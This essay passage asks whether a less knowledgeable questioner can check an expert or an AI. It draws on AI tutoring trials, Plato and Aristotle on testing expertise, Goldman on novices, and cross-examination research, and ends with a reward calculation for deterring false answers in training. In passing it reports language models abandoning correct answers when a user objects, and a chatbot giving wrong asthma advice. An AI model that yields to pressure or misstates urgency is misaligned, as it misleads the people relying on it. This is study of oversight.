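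*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. A pupil who made a mistake got a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which an AI drafted Socratic messages and a human tutor approved or changed them. The success rate on the first question of the next topic was 56.2% for pupils given hints, 60.7% for those who chatted with a human tutor, and 66.2% for those who had the AI-drafted chats. The AI-drafted chats were clearly better than the hints. Their lead over human tutors was less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Tutors most often edited the AI's drafts to change the pace, because pupils who had already got the answer were tired of being asked about it.

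Results in ordinary schooling are more modest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same practice platform achieves without AI. The median pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and many messages were one or two words long. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to succeed, but gains on a test a week later were marginal.

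*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. AI tools designed by the students' own instructors raised scores on supervised exams by about 0.3 standard deviations. Nineteen classes used some form of Socratic coaching, but they usually combined it with other tools, and the trial was too small to measure the coaching's effect separately.

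There is better evidence that giving students the answers can do harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students with access did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam, which they took unaided. According to Asher and colleagues, a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

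So questions can help people learn, though the benefit is often small. What the tutors knew matters more for oversight. Asher and colleagues gave theirs the correct equation and a written explanation of it. The LearnLM team gave theirs an account of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) even presents withholding a known answer as the hardest part of such a tutor's job. None of these trials compared a tutor that had the answer with one that did not, so we cannot tell from them how well Socratic teaching would work without it.

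### Chains of questions for language models

Researchers have also used questions to get better answers out of language models, sometimes when no one in the exchange knew the answer. In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), an early method named after the midwife, a program asks a model to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false. It then repeats the process with each explanation, producing a branching tree.

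*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes how the program prunes this tree, keeping a statement only if the model gives opposite verdicts on it and its negation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is whether a whale can drown. The model might offer "whales breathe air" for yes and "animals that live in water cannot drown" for no. The program keeps the first statement if the model accepts it and rejects its negation, and drops the second if the model accepts both it and its negation. Standard software called a MAX-SAT solver then finds the assignment of true and false that best fits the remaining statements, giving more weight to those in which the model has more confidence.

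This is an automated elenchus with a rule for choosing which claim to give up. On three tests of common sense and fact-checking, it did better than the other prompting methods of the time, including asking the model to reason step by step. But the rule favours the claims the model makes most confidently and consistently, so an entrenched misconception would survive.

Later methods break a problem into smaller questions. *Socratic-MCTS* (2025) searches through chains of sub-questions and answers about an image, using models that had no special training in reasoning. The largest gain the paper highlights is 9%, in the liberal-arts categories of one benchmark. The method may help less with newer models that already reason step by step before answering.

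Spreading a task over a conversation can also make the answers worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models, giving them the details of a task either all at once or over several turns. Performance was 30–40% lower on average in the multi-turn version, and it fell as much for the best models of early 2025 as for small ones. Putting the same pieces together in a single message did not cause the same drop, so lost information did not explain it. A long examination is a different kind of conversation, but a questioner should not assume that later answers will be better than earlier ones.

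The education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides put the *Meno* problem to ChatGPT-4. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* and the American Mathematical Society's column *Tony's Take October 2025* (2025) both describe the conversation. The chatbot did not make the slave-boy's mistake, even when the researchers tried to lead it there. It correctly multiplied the side by the square root of two. When they objected that this was only an approximation, it stuck to algebra. It gave the diagonal only after they said they were disappointed that it could not give an "elegant and exact" answer. When they asked about Plato's dialogue directly, its answers showed good knowledge of the text.

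They then asked it to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. It correctly replied that the rectangle's diagonal would not work, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. One solution is to draw a square on each of two adjacent sides and use the squares' diagonals as the new sides. For a two-by-three rectangle, these are 2√2 and 3√2, so the new area is 12, twice the original 6. The researchers taught the chatbot this construction, and with some prompting it used the same technique on a triangle.

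Current models are much better at mathematics, so the rectangle error is little evidence of what they can do. The conversation is more useful for showing what the questioners contributed. Marco and Stylianides kept pressing for the diagonal because they knew it existed, and they rejected the claim about rectangles because they knew a counterexample. Someone who didn't know any geometry would have had no reason to continue past the algebraic answer until a geometrical one came, and would probably have believed the claim about rectangles.

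### A weaker model questions a stronger one

Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, had the party that knew less ask the questions. They paired two small language models with a teacher model roughly ten times their size. Each small model could ask five questions about a problem it usually failed. The researchers told the teacher to clarify without giving the final answer. After each reply, the small model attempted the problem five times, and the researchers recorded whether at least one attempt was right.

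On school mathematics problems, the chance of at least one success rose by 85 percentage points for one small model and 78 for the other. On programming problems, the gains were 47 and 65 points. After training on the questions that had helped most, the small models needed three fewer turns to do as well as before. A questioner therefore does not have to know the answer to get it from someone who does.

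But the experiment made this easy. The researchers kept only problems that the teacher could solve, and the teacher was trying to help. The small model also did not have to recognise the right answer. If it produced four wrong solutions and one right one, the researchers counted that as a success using an answer key, while a person in the same position would still have to pick one of the five. The training also depended on the answer key, which the researchers used to decide which questions had been helpful.

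The comparison between teaching and oversight first fails here, because the teacher steers towards a known answer, while in oversight only the respondent may have it. One advantage is that the overseer can simply ask for the answer instead of building it out of small steps, as Socrates did with the boy. But it is hard for the overseer to know whether the reply is right. Socrates stops when the boy reaches the diagonal, and Asher's tutor confirms an equation when it matches the correct one, but the man with asthma has no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's reply.

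Steering is also riskier for the patient than for a teacher. If he asks, "I can still talk, so it's safe to wait until morning, isn't it?", he has supplied the conclusion he hopes is true. He would do better with a question like the one that led the boy to sixteen, an answer that showed his first guess was wrong. That question worked because Socrates and the boy could both count the squares, whereas the patient may have only the chatbot to check with.

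## Can someone without the knowledge expose someone who only claims it?

A patient who cannot check a chatbot's answer about asthma might instead try to find out whether the chatbot knows enough about asthma to be worth believing. Socrates spent much of his life testing people this way. But Plato also has him argue that nobody can test a claim to knowledge without already having that knowledge.

### Why only a doctor could recognise a doctor

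The argument comes from Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Socrates is discussing temperance with Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, who defines it as a "science of science", the knowledge of what is knowledge and what is not. They agree that people would benefit greatly from being able to tell what they and others know. People could then attempt only what they understood and leave the rest to those who understood it, so they would make no mistakes in running a household or a city.

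Socrates argues that Critias's science could not provide this benefit (170a–171c):

1. Every branch of knowledge has its own subject. The subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. Someone who knows only about knowledge can therefore tell, at best, that a man knows something. He cannot tell that what the man knows is medicine.
3. To find that out, he has to examine the man on health and disease, because they are what distinguishes medicine from other knowledge.
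4. He must ask whether what the man says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right.
5. Nobody can judge either of these things without knowing medicine.
6. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who wrongly thinks he is one.

An earlier scene in the dialogue fits this conclusion. In Tsouna's 2022 translation, *Charmides, or On Temperance*, Critias wants to introduce his young cousin Charmides to Socrates, so he passes Socrates off as a doctor who can cure the boy's morning headaches. Socrates plays along, saying he has a leaf for the purpose and that good doctors will not treat the eyes without the head, or the head without the rest of the body. Charmides has heard doctors talk like this and heartily agrees. This remark about good doctors is the only thing he can check, and it is true even though Socrates is not a doctor.

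The argument also threatens Socrates' own practice. He says he has no knowledge of piety or courage, yet he questions people who claim to have it and concludes that they do not. If step 5 holds for those subjects too, he could not have found this out. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, describes the resulting conflict between two dialogues. In the *Apology*, knowing one's own ignorance is the wisdom everyone should seek, while in the *Charmides* Socrates argues that such knowledge is impossible and would be useless anyway. Rasmussen thinks Plato left the conflict as a challenge to his readers, who have to work out what is wrong with the model of knowledge behind the argument.

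Elsewhere in the *Apology*, Socrates says that the craftsmen he questioned really did know their crafts, which he did not know himself. He doesn't explain how he could tell, but someone who cannot make a shoe can still tell whether it fits. Laypeople can often judge an expert's results, so step 5 is too strong as a general rule. This is harder in medicine, where patients sometimes recover despite bad treatment and die despite good treatment.

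### Experts who change their minds

The *Charmides* argument assumes that testing a doctor means finding out whether his statements are true. The philosopher Jyl Gentzler looks for another test in the conditions Socrates places on knowledge, one of which is that an expert's answers must stay the same. In *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, Gentzler notes that Euthyphro and Hippias waver between asserting a claim and denying it when Socrates questions them. Socrates can therefore tell that they aren't experts without knowing which of their answers is right.

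Hippias, a travelling teacher who claims to be an expert on beauty, says in the *Hippias Major* that gold is what makes things beautiful. Socrates asks him whether a golden spoon or a figwood one is better suited to a pot of soup. Hippias has to choose the wooden spoon, which won't crack the pot. Socrates needed to know something about soup to ask this, but not to have a theory of beauty.

This preserves only half of what Critias wanted. Socrates can discover that someone is not an expert, but consistent answers do not prove that someone is, because a stubborn man or one who has rehearsed will also give them. The city where everybody leaves decisions to experts would still have no way of finding them.

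### Aristotle's art of examination

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, did not think that a contradiction was enough even to expose ignorance. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, his treatise on deceptive arguments, he observes that sophists can entangle people who really do know their subject. One of his examples is Bryson's attempt to show that one can construct a straight-sided figure with the same area as a given circle. *The Aristotelian elenchus*, a chapter that follows Robert Bolton's interpretation of Aristotle, reconstructs the argument. We can construct a polygon smaller than the circle and a larger one. Wherever there is something larger and something smaller, there is also something equal. So there must be a constructible polygon equal to the circle.

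The general principle is false of figures that geometers can construct with ruler and compass, though it sounds like common sense. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that no such construction exists for the circle. A competent geometer might accept the principle without thinking and so contradict something he correctly believes. That would show carelessness in argument rather than ignorance of geometry. This is a difficulty for Benson's reading of Socrates, on which inconsistent beliefs are enough to disprove a claim to knowledge.

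Aristotle calls the proper kind of testing *peirastic*, from the Greek for a trial or test. He says a person can practise it without knowing the subject, and that everybody does so in an amateur way when making "a rough trial of those who profess to know things". The questioner relies on consequences of the subject that laypeople may also know. Someone can know these consequences and still be ignorant of the subject, but anyone who does not know them must be ignorant of it.

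This directly answers step 5 of the argument in the *Charmides*. Laypeople know some truths about health that every doctor must also know. If a supposed doctor denies one of these truths, or says things that conflict with it, laypeople can tell that he isn't a doctor, even if they can't judge the rest of what he says.

Scholars disagree about what these shared truths are. Aristotle calls them "common things", and many commentators take him to mean principles that apply to every subject. *The Aristotelian elenchus* takes them to be facts about the particular subject that ordinary people happen to know. If a lay questioner has only general principles, she can find inconsistencies, but these don't prove ignorance, because a good geometer may have them too. To expose real ignorance she needs facts about the subject, and she can do so only on the points those facts cover.

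Aristotle's definition of peirastic leaves a similar doubt. According to *The Aristotelian elenchus*, the premises must be things that the respondent believes and that anyone with the knowledge is bound to know. The translation that Rapp and Hasper (2013) include in *Fallacious Arguments in Ancient Philosophy* has "or" in place of "and". On that version, the respondent's own opinions would be enough, and Aristotle would be much closer to Socrates. Rapp and Hasper also report that Bolton thinks Aristotle was setting down Socrates' practice as a method, and that Louis-André Dorion strongly disagrees.

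Whichever reading is right, the questioner has to avoid Bryson's mistake. His principle seemed to be something everyone knows, geometers included, and it took some skill to see that it wasn't. *The Aristotelian elenchus* notes that Aristotle expects a skilled examiner to tell real common truths from apparent ones. An untrained examiner is more likely to "refute" a real doctor with folk wisdom. The need for this skill may be why *Aristotle's Socratic Peirastic* treats the art of examining as a kind of expert knowledge.

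### A test that works in one direction

According to Aristotle's description, any expert knows the common things. Failing a test on them therefore shows that someone is not an expert, but passing it does not show that he is one.

Suppose a client knows nothing about investment. An adviser tells her that a fund fell by 50% last year and rose by 50% this year, so it is back where it started. She asks what £1,000 in the fund was worth after the fall, and he says £500. She asks what half of £500 is, and he says £250. The original £1,000 is therefore now worth only £750. The adviser accepted each step, and a competent investment adviser must be able to do this sum. The mistake is clearly his belief that the fund has fully recovered, since he is very unlikely to give up the arithmetic.

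She then goes to a second adviser, a swindler, who tells her that his fund earns 1% a month. She asks what £1,000 would be worth after a year, and he correctly says £1,126.83, with monthly compounding. He names the shares he says he buys and explains why the returns are so steady. When she asks for £100 back, he pays at once, using another client's deposit. He has never bought a share, but his answers are consistent with each other and with everything she knows. Further questions will mostly give him more chances to sound competent. She could catch him by writing to the bank that supposedly holds the shares, but then she would be relying on the bank's answer rather than his.

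Some invented figures show how lopsided such a test can be. Suppose 100 people in a city claim to be doctors, and 50 of them are frauds. A layperson questions them all. Of the real doctors, 49 pass and one fails. The frauds have done some reading, so 40 pass and 10 fail.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real doctors | 49 | 1 |
| Frauds | 40 | 10 |
| Share who are frauds | 45% | 91% |

Someone who fails is very probably a fraud. The chance that someone who passes is a real doctor is only slightly above the initial 50%. If only 5 of the frauds had passed, a pass would have been strong evidence, because 49 of the 54 people who passed would have been real doctors. But the layperson can use only questions whose answers laypeople know, and a fraud can learn those answers as easily as anyone. Computer scientists have designed questions that someone making a false claim can pass only by luck, but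 these depend on mathematical structure that ordinary medical claims lack.

A language model will rarely fail a test of common knowledge like this one, because it has read far more of what laypeople know about medicine than any layperson has. The patient therefore learns little when it passes. The asthma advice was wrong about urgency, which common knowledge does little to help the patient judge.

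Lane (2024), in a lecture on experts and politics, also draws from Socrates' questioning the lesson that people with real expertise in some respects can still be prone to motivated reasoning. A patient who correctly judges that his doctor is an expert and not a pretender may therefore still be wrong to believe him on a particular point.

### The novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which expert to believe when experts contradict each other. By a novice he means someone, such as a juror hearing opposing expert witnesses, who has no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to settle the dispute. He considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

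The experts' arguments are the only one of the five sources of evidence that the novice can get entirely by listening and asking questions. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. An expert's case usually rests on esoteric statements, so the novice cannot tell whether its premises are true and may not be able to tell how well they support the conclusion. But she can still notice when one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman allows that this is some evidence that the first knows more.

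A quick, smooth reply is weak evidence of expertise, because the novice can see that an expert has replied but not whether the reply is any good. An expert can also learn to reply this way without learning more about the subject. Goldman points out that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses may seem better informed than they are. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias similarly boasts that if he and a doctor competed before an assembly to be chosen as the city's physician, the assembly would choose him.

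The number of experts on each side is better evidence when they reached their opinions independently. Suppose that a question has two answers, equally likely at the start, and that an expert gets such questions right 80% of the time. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same answer, the chance that they are right is 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94%. If the second person is a disciple who repeats whatever the first one says, the chance stays at 80%. Even a thousand such disciples would not raise it, because they would have repeated a wrong answer too.

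Goldman concludes from cases like this that additional believers add no evidence if their beliefs depend entirely on someone else's. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is always true. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. The principle might fail if disciples chose their teacher carefully from many candidates and would have left if he had made serious mistakes. Their agreement would then be some evidence that he is reliable, even if they now believe whatever he tells them. A novice would need to know how they chose him before deciding how much their agreement is worth.

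If only doctors can recognise doctors, as the *Charmides* concludes, then doctors can examine the candidates for a credential and patients can look for the certificate. But the patient then has to trust the examiners, and she can test them no better than she can test her own doctor. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* similarly distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. Evidence about the experts' interests has a similar limit. A novice who learns that a drug company paid one of the experts has a reason to discount that expert's opinion, but often both sides have something to gain. A bias shared by a whole profession will also not show up as a difference between two of its members.

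A track record is the best answer to step 5, because it can turn an esoteric claim into one that anyone can check. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow the calculations an astronomer uses to predict an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Several correct predictions are good evidence that the astronomer knows something other people do not, and so is more likely to be right about other questions in astronomy. The novice can therefore identify an expert without becoming one. But she has to wait for the eclipses to check the predictions, and the man with asthma needs to decide tonight.

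One objection to all these signs is that using them well takes some of the expertise a novice lacks. She has to know which credentials are relevant, which experts are really independent, and which past successes resemble the present question. The objection seems right if the signs have to justify trust from scratch. It is less serious if they only have to improve on a guess, and Goldman did not claim that they would always settle the matter.

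The asthma case shows how serious the difficulty can be. The chatbot's mixed results in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues are the kind of track record that Goldman recommends consulting. A patient who had heard only about its successes would trust it too much. One who had also heard about its mistakes would still have to work out, quite possibly by asking the chatbot, whether it handles cases like his well.

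## Does cross-examination in court make testimony more accurate?

Lawyers often have to question experts who know far more about the subject than they do, and many lawyers trust cross-examination to compensate for this gap in knowledge. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", in a passage quoted in full in Stryker (1952), *Cross-Examination*. The only evidence Wigmore offers in the passage is the experience of lawyers. He admits that a skilful lawyer may "make the truth appear like falsehood", but thinks that proper control can remedy this.

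According to Epstein, a law professor, judges at every level still treat cross-examination as both necessary and sufficient for testing many kinds of evidence. Psychologists have been checking this belief since the 1970s, with mostly discouraging results. However, their experiments focus mainly on the questions, and lawyers in court have many other ways to test testimony.

### What a lawyer has besides questions

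A witness swears or promises to tell the truth, then answers questions from the side that called them (direct examination) and afterwards from the other side (cross-examination). A witness who knowingly lies about a point that matters to the case can go to prison for perjury, but an honest mistake is not a crime.

The lawyer also arrives with evidence. Before the trial, each side usually has to show the other certain documents, and American lawyers can often question witnesses under oath in a deposition. Suppose a surgeon testifies that he checked a scan before operating, but said in his deposition that he could not remember. The lawyer gets him to repeat his new account and then reads out the earlier one. Stryker advises making the witness admit such a conflict himself, because jurors find this far more striking than hearing about it later from someone else. As in a Socratic refutation,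 the conflict doesn't show which version is true. But the hospital's computer may have an independent record of when someone opened the scan.

In a technical case, the lawyer can hire a rival expert to explain where the witness's report is weak and what to ask about it. This help is important because, as LSU Law Center's *Cross-Examination* points out, the theory behind cross-examination assumes that lawyers know the technicalities well enough to recognise the truth when they hear it.

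A cross-examiner may also ask leading questions, which suggest the answer ("You never looked at the scan, did you?") and give the witness little chance to explain. Because a judge or jury decides the case, the lawyer can attack the testimony without having to judge it fairly.

Trial lawyers learn never to ask a question unless they know the answer. Irving Younger, an American law teacher, made this the fourth of his ten commandments of cross-examination. *The 4th Commandment* (2011), a post on a trial lawyers' blog, illustrates it with Younger's story of a man on trial for biting off someone's nose. The defence lawyer gets an eyewitness to admit that he never saw the bite. In the well-known ending, the lawyer then asks how he can know that the defendant did it, and the witness replies that he saw the defendant spit the nose out.

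The State Bar of Michigan justifies the rule on the grounds that cross-examination is not the time for discovery. Lawyers should find out the answers before the trial and ask only questions where they have material to contradict the witness. Temple Law School's *Are The "10 Commandments of Cross-Examination" Sufficient?* notes that Younger expected masters of the craft to break his commandments. But in general a good cross-examiner is trying to show the jury something, not learn it. *Wigmore vs. Rumpole* (2012), from the same blog as the story about the nose, concludes that cross-examination can help to expose falsehood but is not much good at discovering truth. Someone who questions an AI because they don't know the answer has to break Younger's commandment with almost every question.

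Stryker describes one case in which he could use only the witness's own testimony. In the 1940s he represented a divorced father who wanted custody of his two daughters. The mother had lived with another man during the marriage, and said that living with a man was the only way to know him. Stryker asked whether this applied to other women. She said that it did for full-grown adults, then that no woman was full-grown until she was over 28, and then that some women matured earlier. This is very close to an elenchus, and her answers held up as badly as Euthyphro's. The trial judge still gave her custody, though a higher court eventually took it away. The questions had exposed confusion in her views about sex, but they had not shown how well she would look after the children.

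### Witnesses who abandon correct answers

Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne review the research on child witnesses, including their own, in *Disorder in the courtroom* (2012). In a 2003 experiment, Zajac and Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them what had happened, along with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of this interview, and then an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, a child who remembered trying on handcuffs had to confirm saying so and answer questions about how heavy they were. The interviewer then said she didn't think it had happened and that someone had told the child to say it. Most of these challenges came from real trial transcripts.

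Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They gave up correct answers as readily as wrong ones, and their final accuracy was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. This was true even of the children who had started with every answer right. In a later experiment, 9- and 10-year-olds were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

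In another experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, children did just as badly when the challenge came within three days of the first interview, so forgetting alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. When a different adult asked the original questions again a week after the challenge, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children still remembered what had happened, but they had agreed with an adult who contradicted them. Repetition caused some of the drop, since accuracy also fell when an interviewer asked the same neutral questions twice. Accuracy fell several times as much after cross-examination.

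These interviewers followed a script and attacked every answer. A real lawyer chooses which answers to attack, but based on whether they hurt the client, not whether they are false. In one experiment, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children without a script. The children had earlier been through repeated, suggestive interviews. Many who had come to believe something false gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

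Adults change their answers too. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them, knowing which four changes to their testimony would help an imaginary client. Sixteen students changed their testimony on at least one of these points and three changed it on three, but nobody changed it on all four. The accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. The sample was small, but the barrister used ordinary courtroom techniques.

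A larger online experiment at the University of Warwick shows how cross-examination can make testimony less accurate even when it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. In the experiment, 151 adults watched a sequence of pictures showing a thief on a campus and answered twenty yes-or-no questions, getting 77% right. A few days later they were asked the questions again, mostly in the style of a cross-examination, and changed 53% of their wrong answers but only 32% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell to about 64%, because most of the first answers had been right. Out of every 100 answers, about 25 went from right to wrong and only 12 from wrong to right. A listener who took each change as a sign that the first answer was false would have been mistaken about two times in three.

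At these rates, a second round of questions improves the testimony only of witnesses who start with fewer than about 62% of their answers right. Accuracy also fell, from 73% to 65%, among thirty people who answered only plain questions both times, so the questioning style did not cause all the changes. Leading questions did no significant harm, but negatives and double negatives, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?", confused people. Still, the arithmetic applies to any respondent who is usually right, as a strong AI often is. Such a respondent has many correct answers to lose and few mistakes to fix, so pressure helps only if it is much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one. Language models also sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects.

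### Witnesses who lie

Wigmore's defenders can reply that most of these witnesses were honest. Wellman's *The Art of Cross-Examination* (1903) distinguished discrediting a witness's testimony from discrediting the witness. The University of Texas School of Law (2016) explains that an honestly mistaken witness clings to what he believes is true, while the cross-examiner has to expose a deliberate liar as a liar. Cross-examination might work better on liars, who have to keep a false story consistent with everything else they say.

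Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested this with 149 children aged about six and nine. They coached some to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and was not coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination then got more of these children to tell the truth about the misdeed than repeating the original questions did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations.

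A judge who sees a child retract a story needs to know whether liars retract more often than truth-tellers. In *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016) had 6- to 11-year-olds play computer games with a parent. Half of the parents coached their children to say that two activities had taken place when neither had. The researchers then questioned the 56 children who reported both activities, truly or falsely. Cross-examination made the liars more accurate and the truth-tellers correspondingly less accurate, so the changes did not show who had been lying. Both groups seem to have changed their answers under pressure, which moved the liars towards the truth.

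This may be due to the usual style of questioning rather than to challenging a witness at all. In Fogliati's 2014 doctoral thesis, *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports*, 157 children aged 8 to 10 faced either conventional cross-examination or an alternative procedure. The alternative uncovered just as many coached reports and led fewer honest children to retract true ones.

Price, Evans and Brubacher (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Canadian government in *Children and the Justice System in Canada*. Their chapter *Children's in-court evidence* reports that cross-examination makes children's testimony much less accurate. The effects are worst below the age of ten, but some remain in adolescence. Courts have been slow to change, and at least one study suggests that the questions have become more complex over the decades. Several countries now use intermediaries, trained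 in child development, who check the lawyer's questions and sometimes put them to the child. This reduces confusion while still allowing the lawyer to challenge the child's testimony, although intermediaries sometimes interrupt too often or at the wrong moment.

### What judges and jurors learn from it

Cross-examination could make a witness's answers less accurate and still help the jury reach a better verdict. Zajac and colleagues acknowledge that the law uses cross-examination to test evidence, not to gather it, and that jurors can take account of how a witness came to change an answer. In an early experiment by John Turtle and Gary Wells, children and adults were less accurate under cross-examination than under direct examination, but mock jurors who watched the recordings learned more about what had happened from the cross-examination. Wells and other colleagues had found in 1979 that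 people were better at telling accurate eyewitnesses from mistaken ones after hostile questioning than after gentle, open-ended questions.

Later results are less encouraging. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, studied witnesses whose confidence had an identifiable and misleading cause. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out from photographs. Half picked the right man, and the other half picked an innocent one because they were shown photographs that left the culprit out. The experimenter then told some of the witnesses "Good job! You got the guy", which tends to make people remember having been surer than they were. A second experimenter asked the witnesses about this praise on camera and pressed those who denied that it had affected them.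 By the end, 92% of the praised witnesses had conceded that it might have.

Another 128 people watched the recordings, half of them without the cross-examination, and said whether they believed each witness had picked the right man.

| Witness | Believed without cross-examination | Believed with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, not praised | 66% | 75% |
| Mistaken, not praised | 36% | 30% |
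| Accurate, praised | 64% | 72% |
| Mistaken, praised | 53% | 61% |

The cross-examination made no statistically significant difference. With or without it, viewers believed the accurate witnesses among those who had been praised 11 percentage points more often than the mistaken ones. The questioner had obtained the crucial admission, but the viewers probably did not realise how much damage praise can do. *Question Type and Cross-Examination*, a McGill University thesis, found a similar result with lying children. Adults recognised the children's lies 49.4% of the time after direct examination and 52.3% after cross-examination, both close to chance.

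Jurors have the same trouble with scientific experts. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes experiments by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera (2019). In a simulated trial, a psychologist testified about an intelligence test she had given. In some versions the test was less reliable, or she knew in advance what result to expect, which can bias the scoring. A well-informed cross-examiner got her to say that this knowledge could make the test invalid, but the 192 mock jurors became no better at judging the quality of her evidence. In two earlier studies, cross-examination did help jurors notice that an experiment had no control group, perhaps because that flaw is easier for laypeople to understand.

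A questioner can therefore ask the right question, get an honest answer, and still gain nothing if the judge does not know what the answer implies. The asthma patient, for example, did not know what the warning sign in his blood meant when the chatbot mentioned it.

A rival expert could explain what such an admission means, but jurors don't always use the help well. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, found that hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors sceptical of all expert testimony instead of more alert to its flaws. Jurors also can't count on lawyers and judges to filter out bad science. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, reports that lawyers also fail to identify flawed research. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes an experiment in which the quality of a study did not affect judges'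 decisions to admit it.

### What the experiments leave out

The best defence of cross-examination is that much of its benefit comes before the questioning starts. A witness who expects a hostile lawyer with documents may decide not to lie, and a lawyer may decide not to call a witness whose testimony would not survive questioning. Experiments that start with testimony already given cannot measure these effects. The coached children also risked nothing by lying, while an adult who lies in court risks prison. Even a promise to tell the truth may have some effect. The Forensic Practice's *Canadian Legislation on the Admissibility of Child Testimony* cites research by Angela Evans and Kang Lee in which such a promise made 8- to 16-year-olds more honest.

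But expecting cross-examination can make testimony worse. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which Wells and colleagues staged a theft and asked witnesses to identify the thief. They warned half of the witnesses that a lawyer would try to discredit them, and told them to rehearse their answers. Among the witnesses who had identified the wrong person, those who were warned were significantly more confident under cross-examination than those who were not. The prospect of questioning may deter people from lying, but honest witnesses who are wrong don't know it, so they can only prepare to defend their mistake.

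Cross-examination can also bring out a motive or a source of bias, which tests of memory do not measure. Scurich and Thompson (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, asked jurors at a county courthouse to consider a hypothetical case that depended on bite-mark evidence. The jurors found the expert less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted having seen irrelevant information that might have biased him. Taking steps to avoid seeing such information largely protected an expert from this attack. Unlike the jurors in Chorn and Kovera's trial, these jurors responded to the quality of the expert's procedure. It may be easier to see why a bite-mark analyst should not know about the rest of the case than why an intelligence tester should not know what score to expect.

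### Rebuilding the courtroom around an AI

Someone questioning a chatbot can ask leading questions freely, but has almost none of a lawyer's other advantages. The chatbot has taken no oath and faces no penalty in that conversation, and the questioner usually has no file of evidence and no expert adviser. The questioner also does the jury's job of judging the answers, so a leading question that produces a worthless answer misleads the person who asked it.

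Earlier statements would be the easiest of these advantages to supply. A developer can save everything a model says, and a questioner could search the log for answers that conflict with the latest one. But a log contains only the model's own statements, so it can be used like the surgeon's deposition but not like the hospital's computer record, which was useful because it came from a separate source.

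A second model could act as the rival expert, suggesting questions and explaining what the answers imply. This would help a questioner who, like Chorn and Kovera's jurors, hears an admission without seeing why it matters. But the questioner would still face Goldman's problem of deciding which of two experts to believe. Levett and Kovera's jurors responded to that problem by trusting neither. In some forms of AI debate, one model can cross-examine another directly.

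A penalty for perjury would have to come from training, where a developer could reduce a model's reward whenever the judge decides an answer was false. Suppose a model gains one point if the judge accepts its answer, loses *L* points if the judge rules it false, and gets nothing for admitting ignorance. If the judge catches a false answer with probability *e*, a false answer earns the model (1 − *e*) − *eL* points on average. Admitting ignorance is better only if *L* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. The penalty must therefore be more than one point if the judge catches half of all false answers, and more than nine if the judge catches one in ten.

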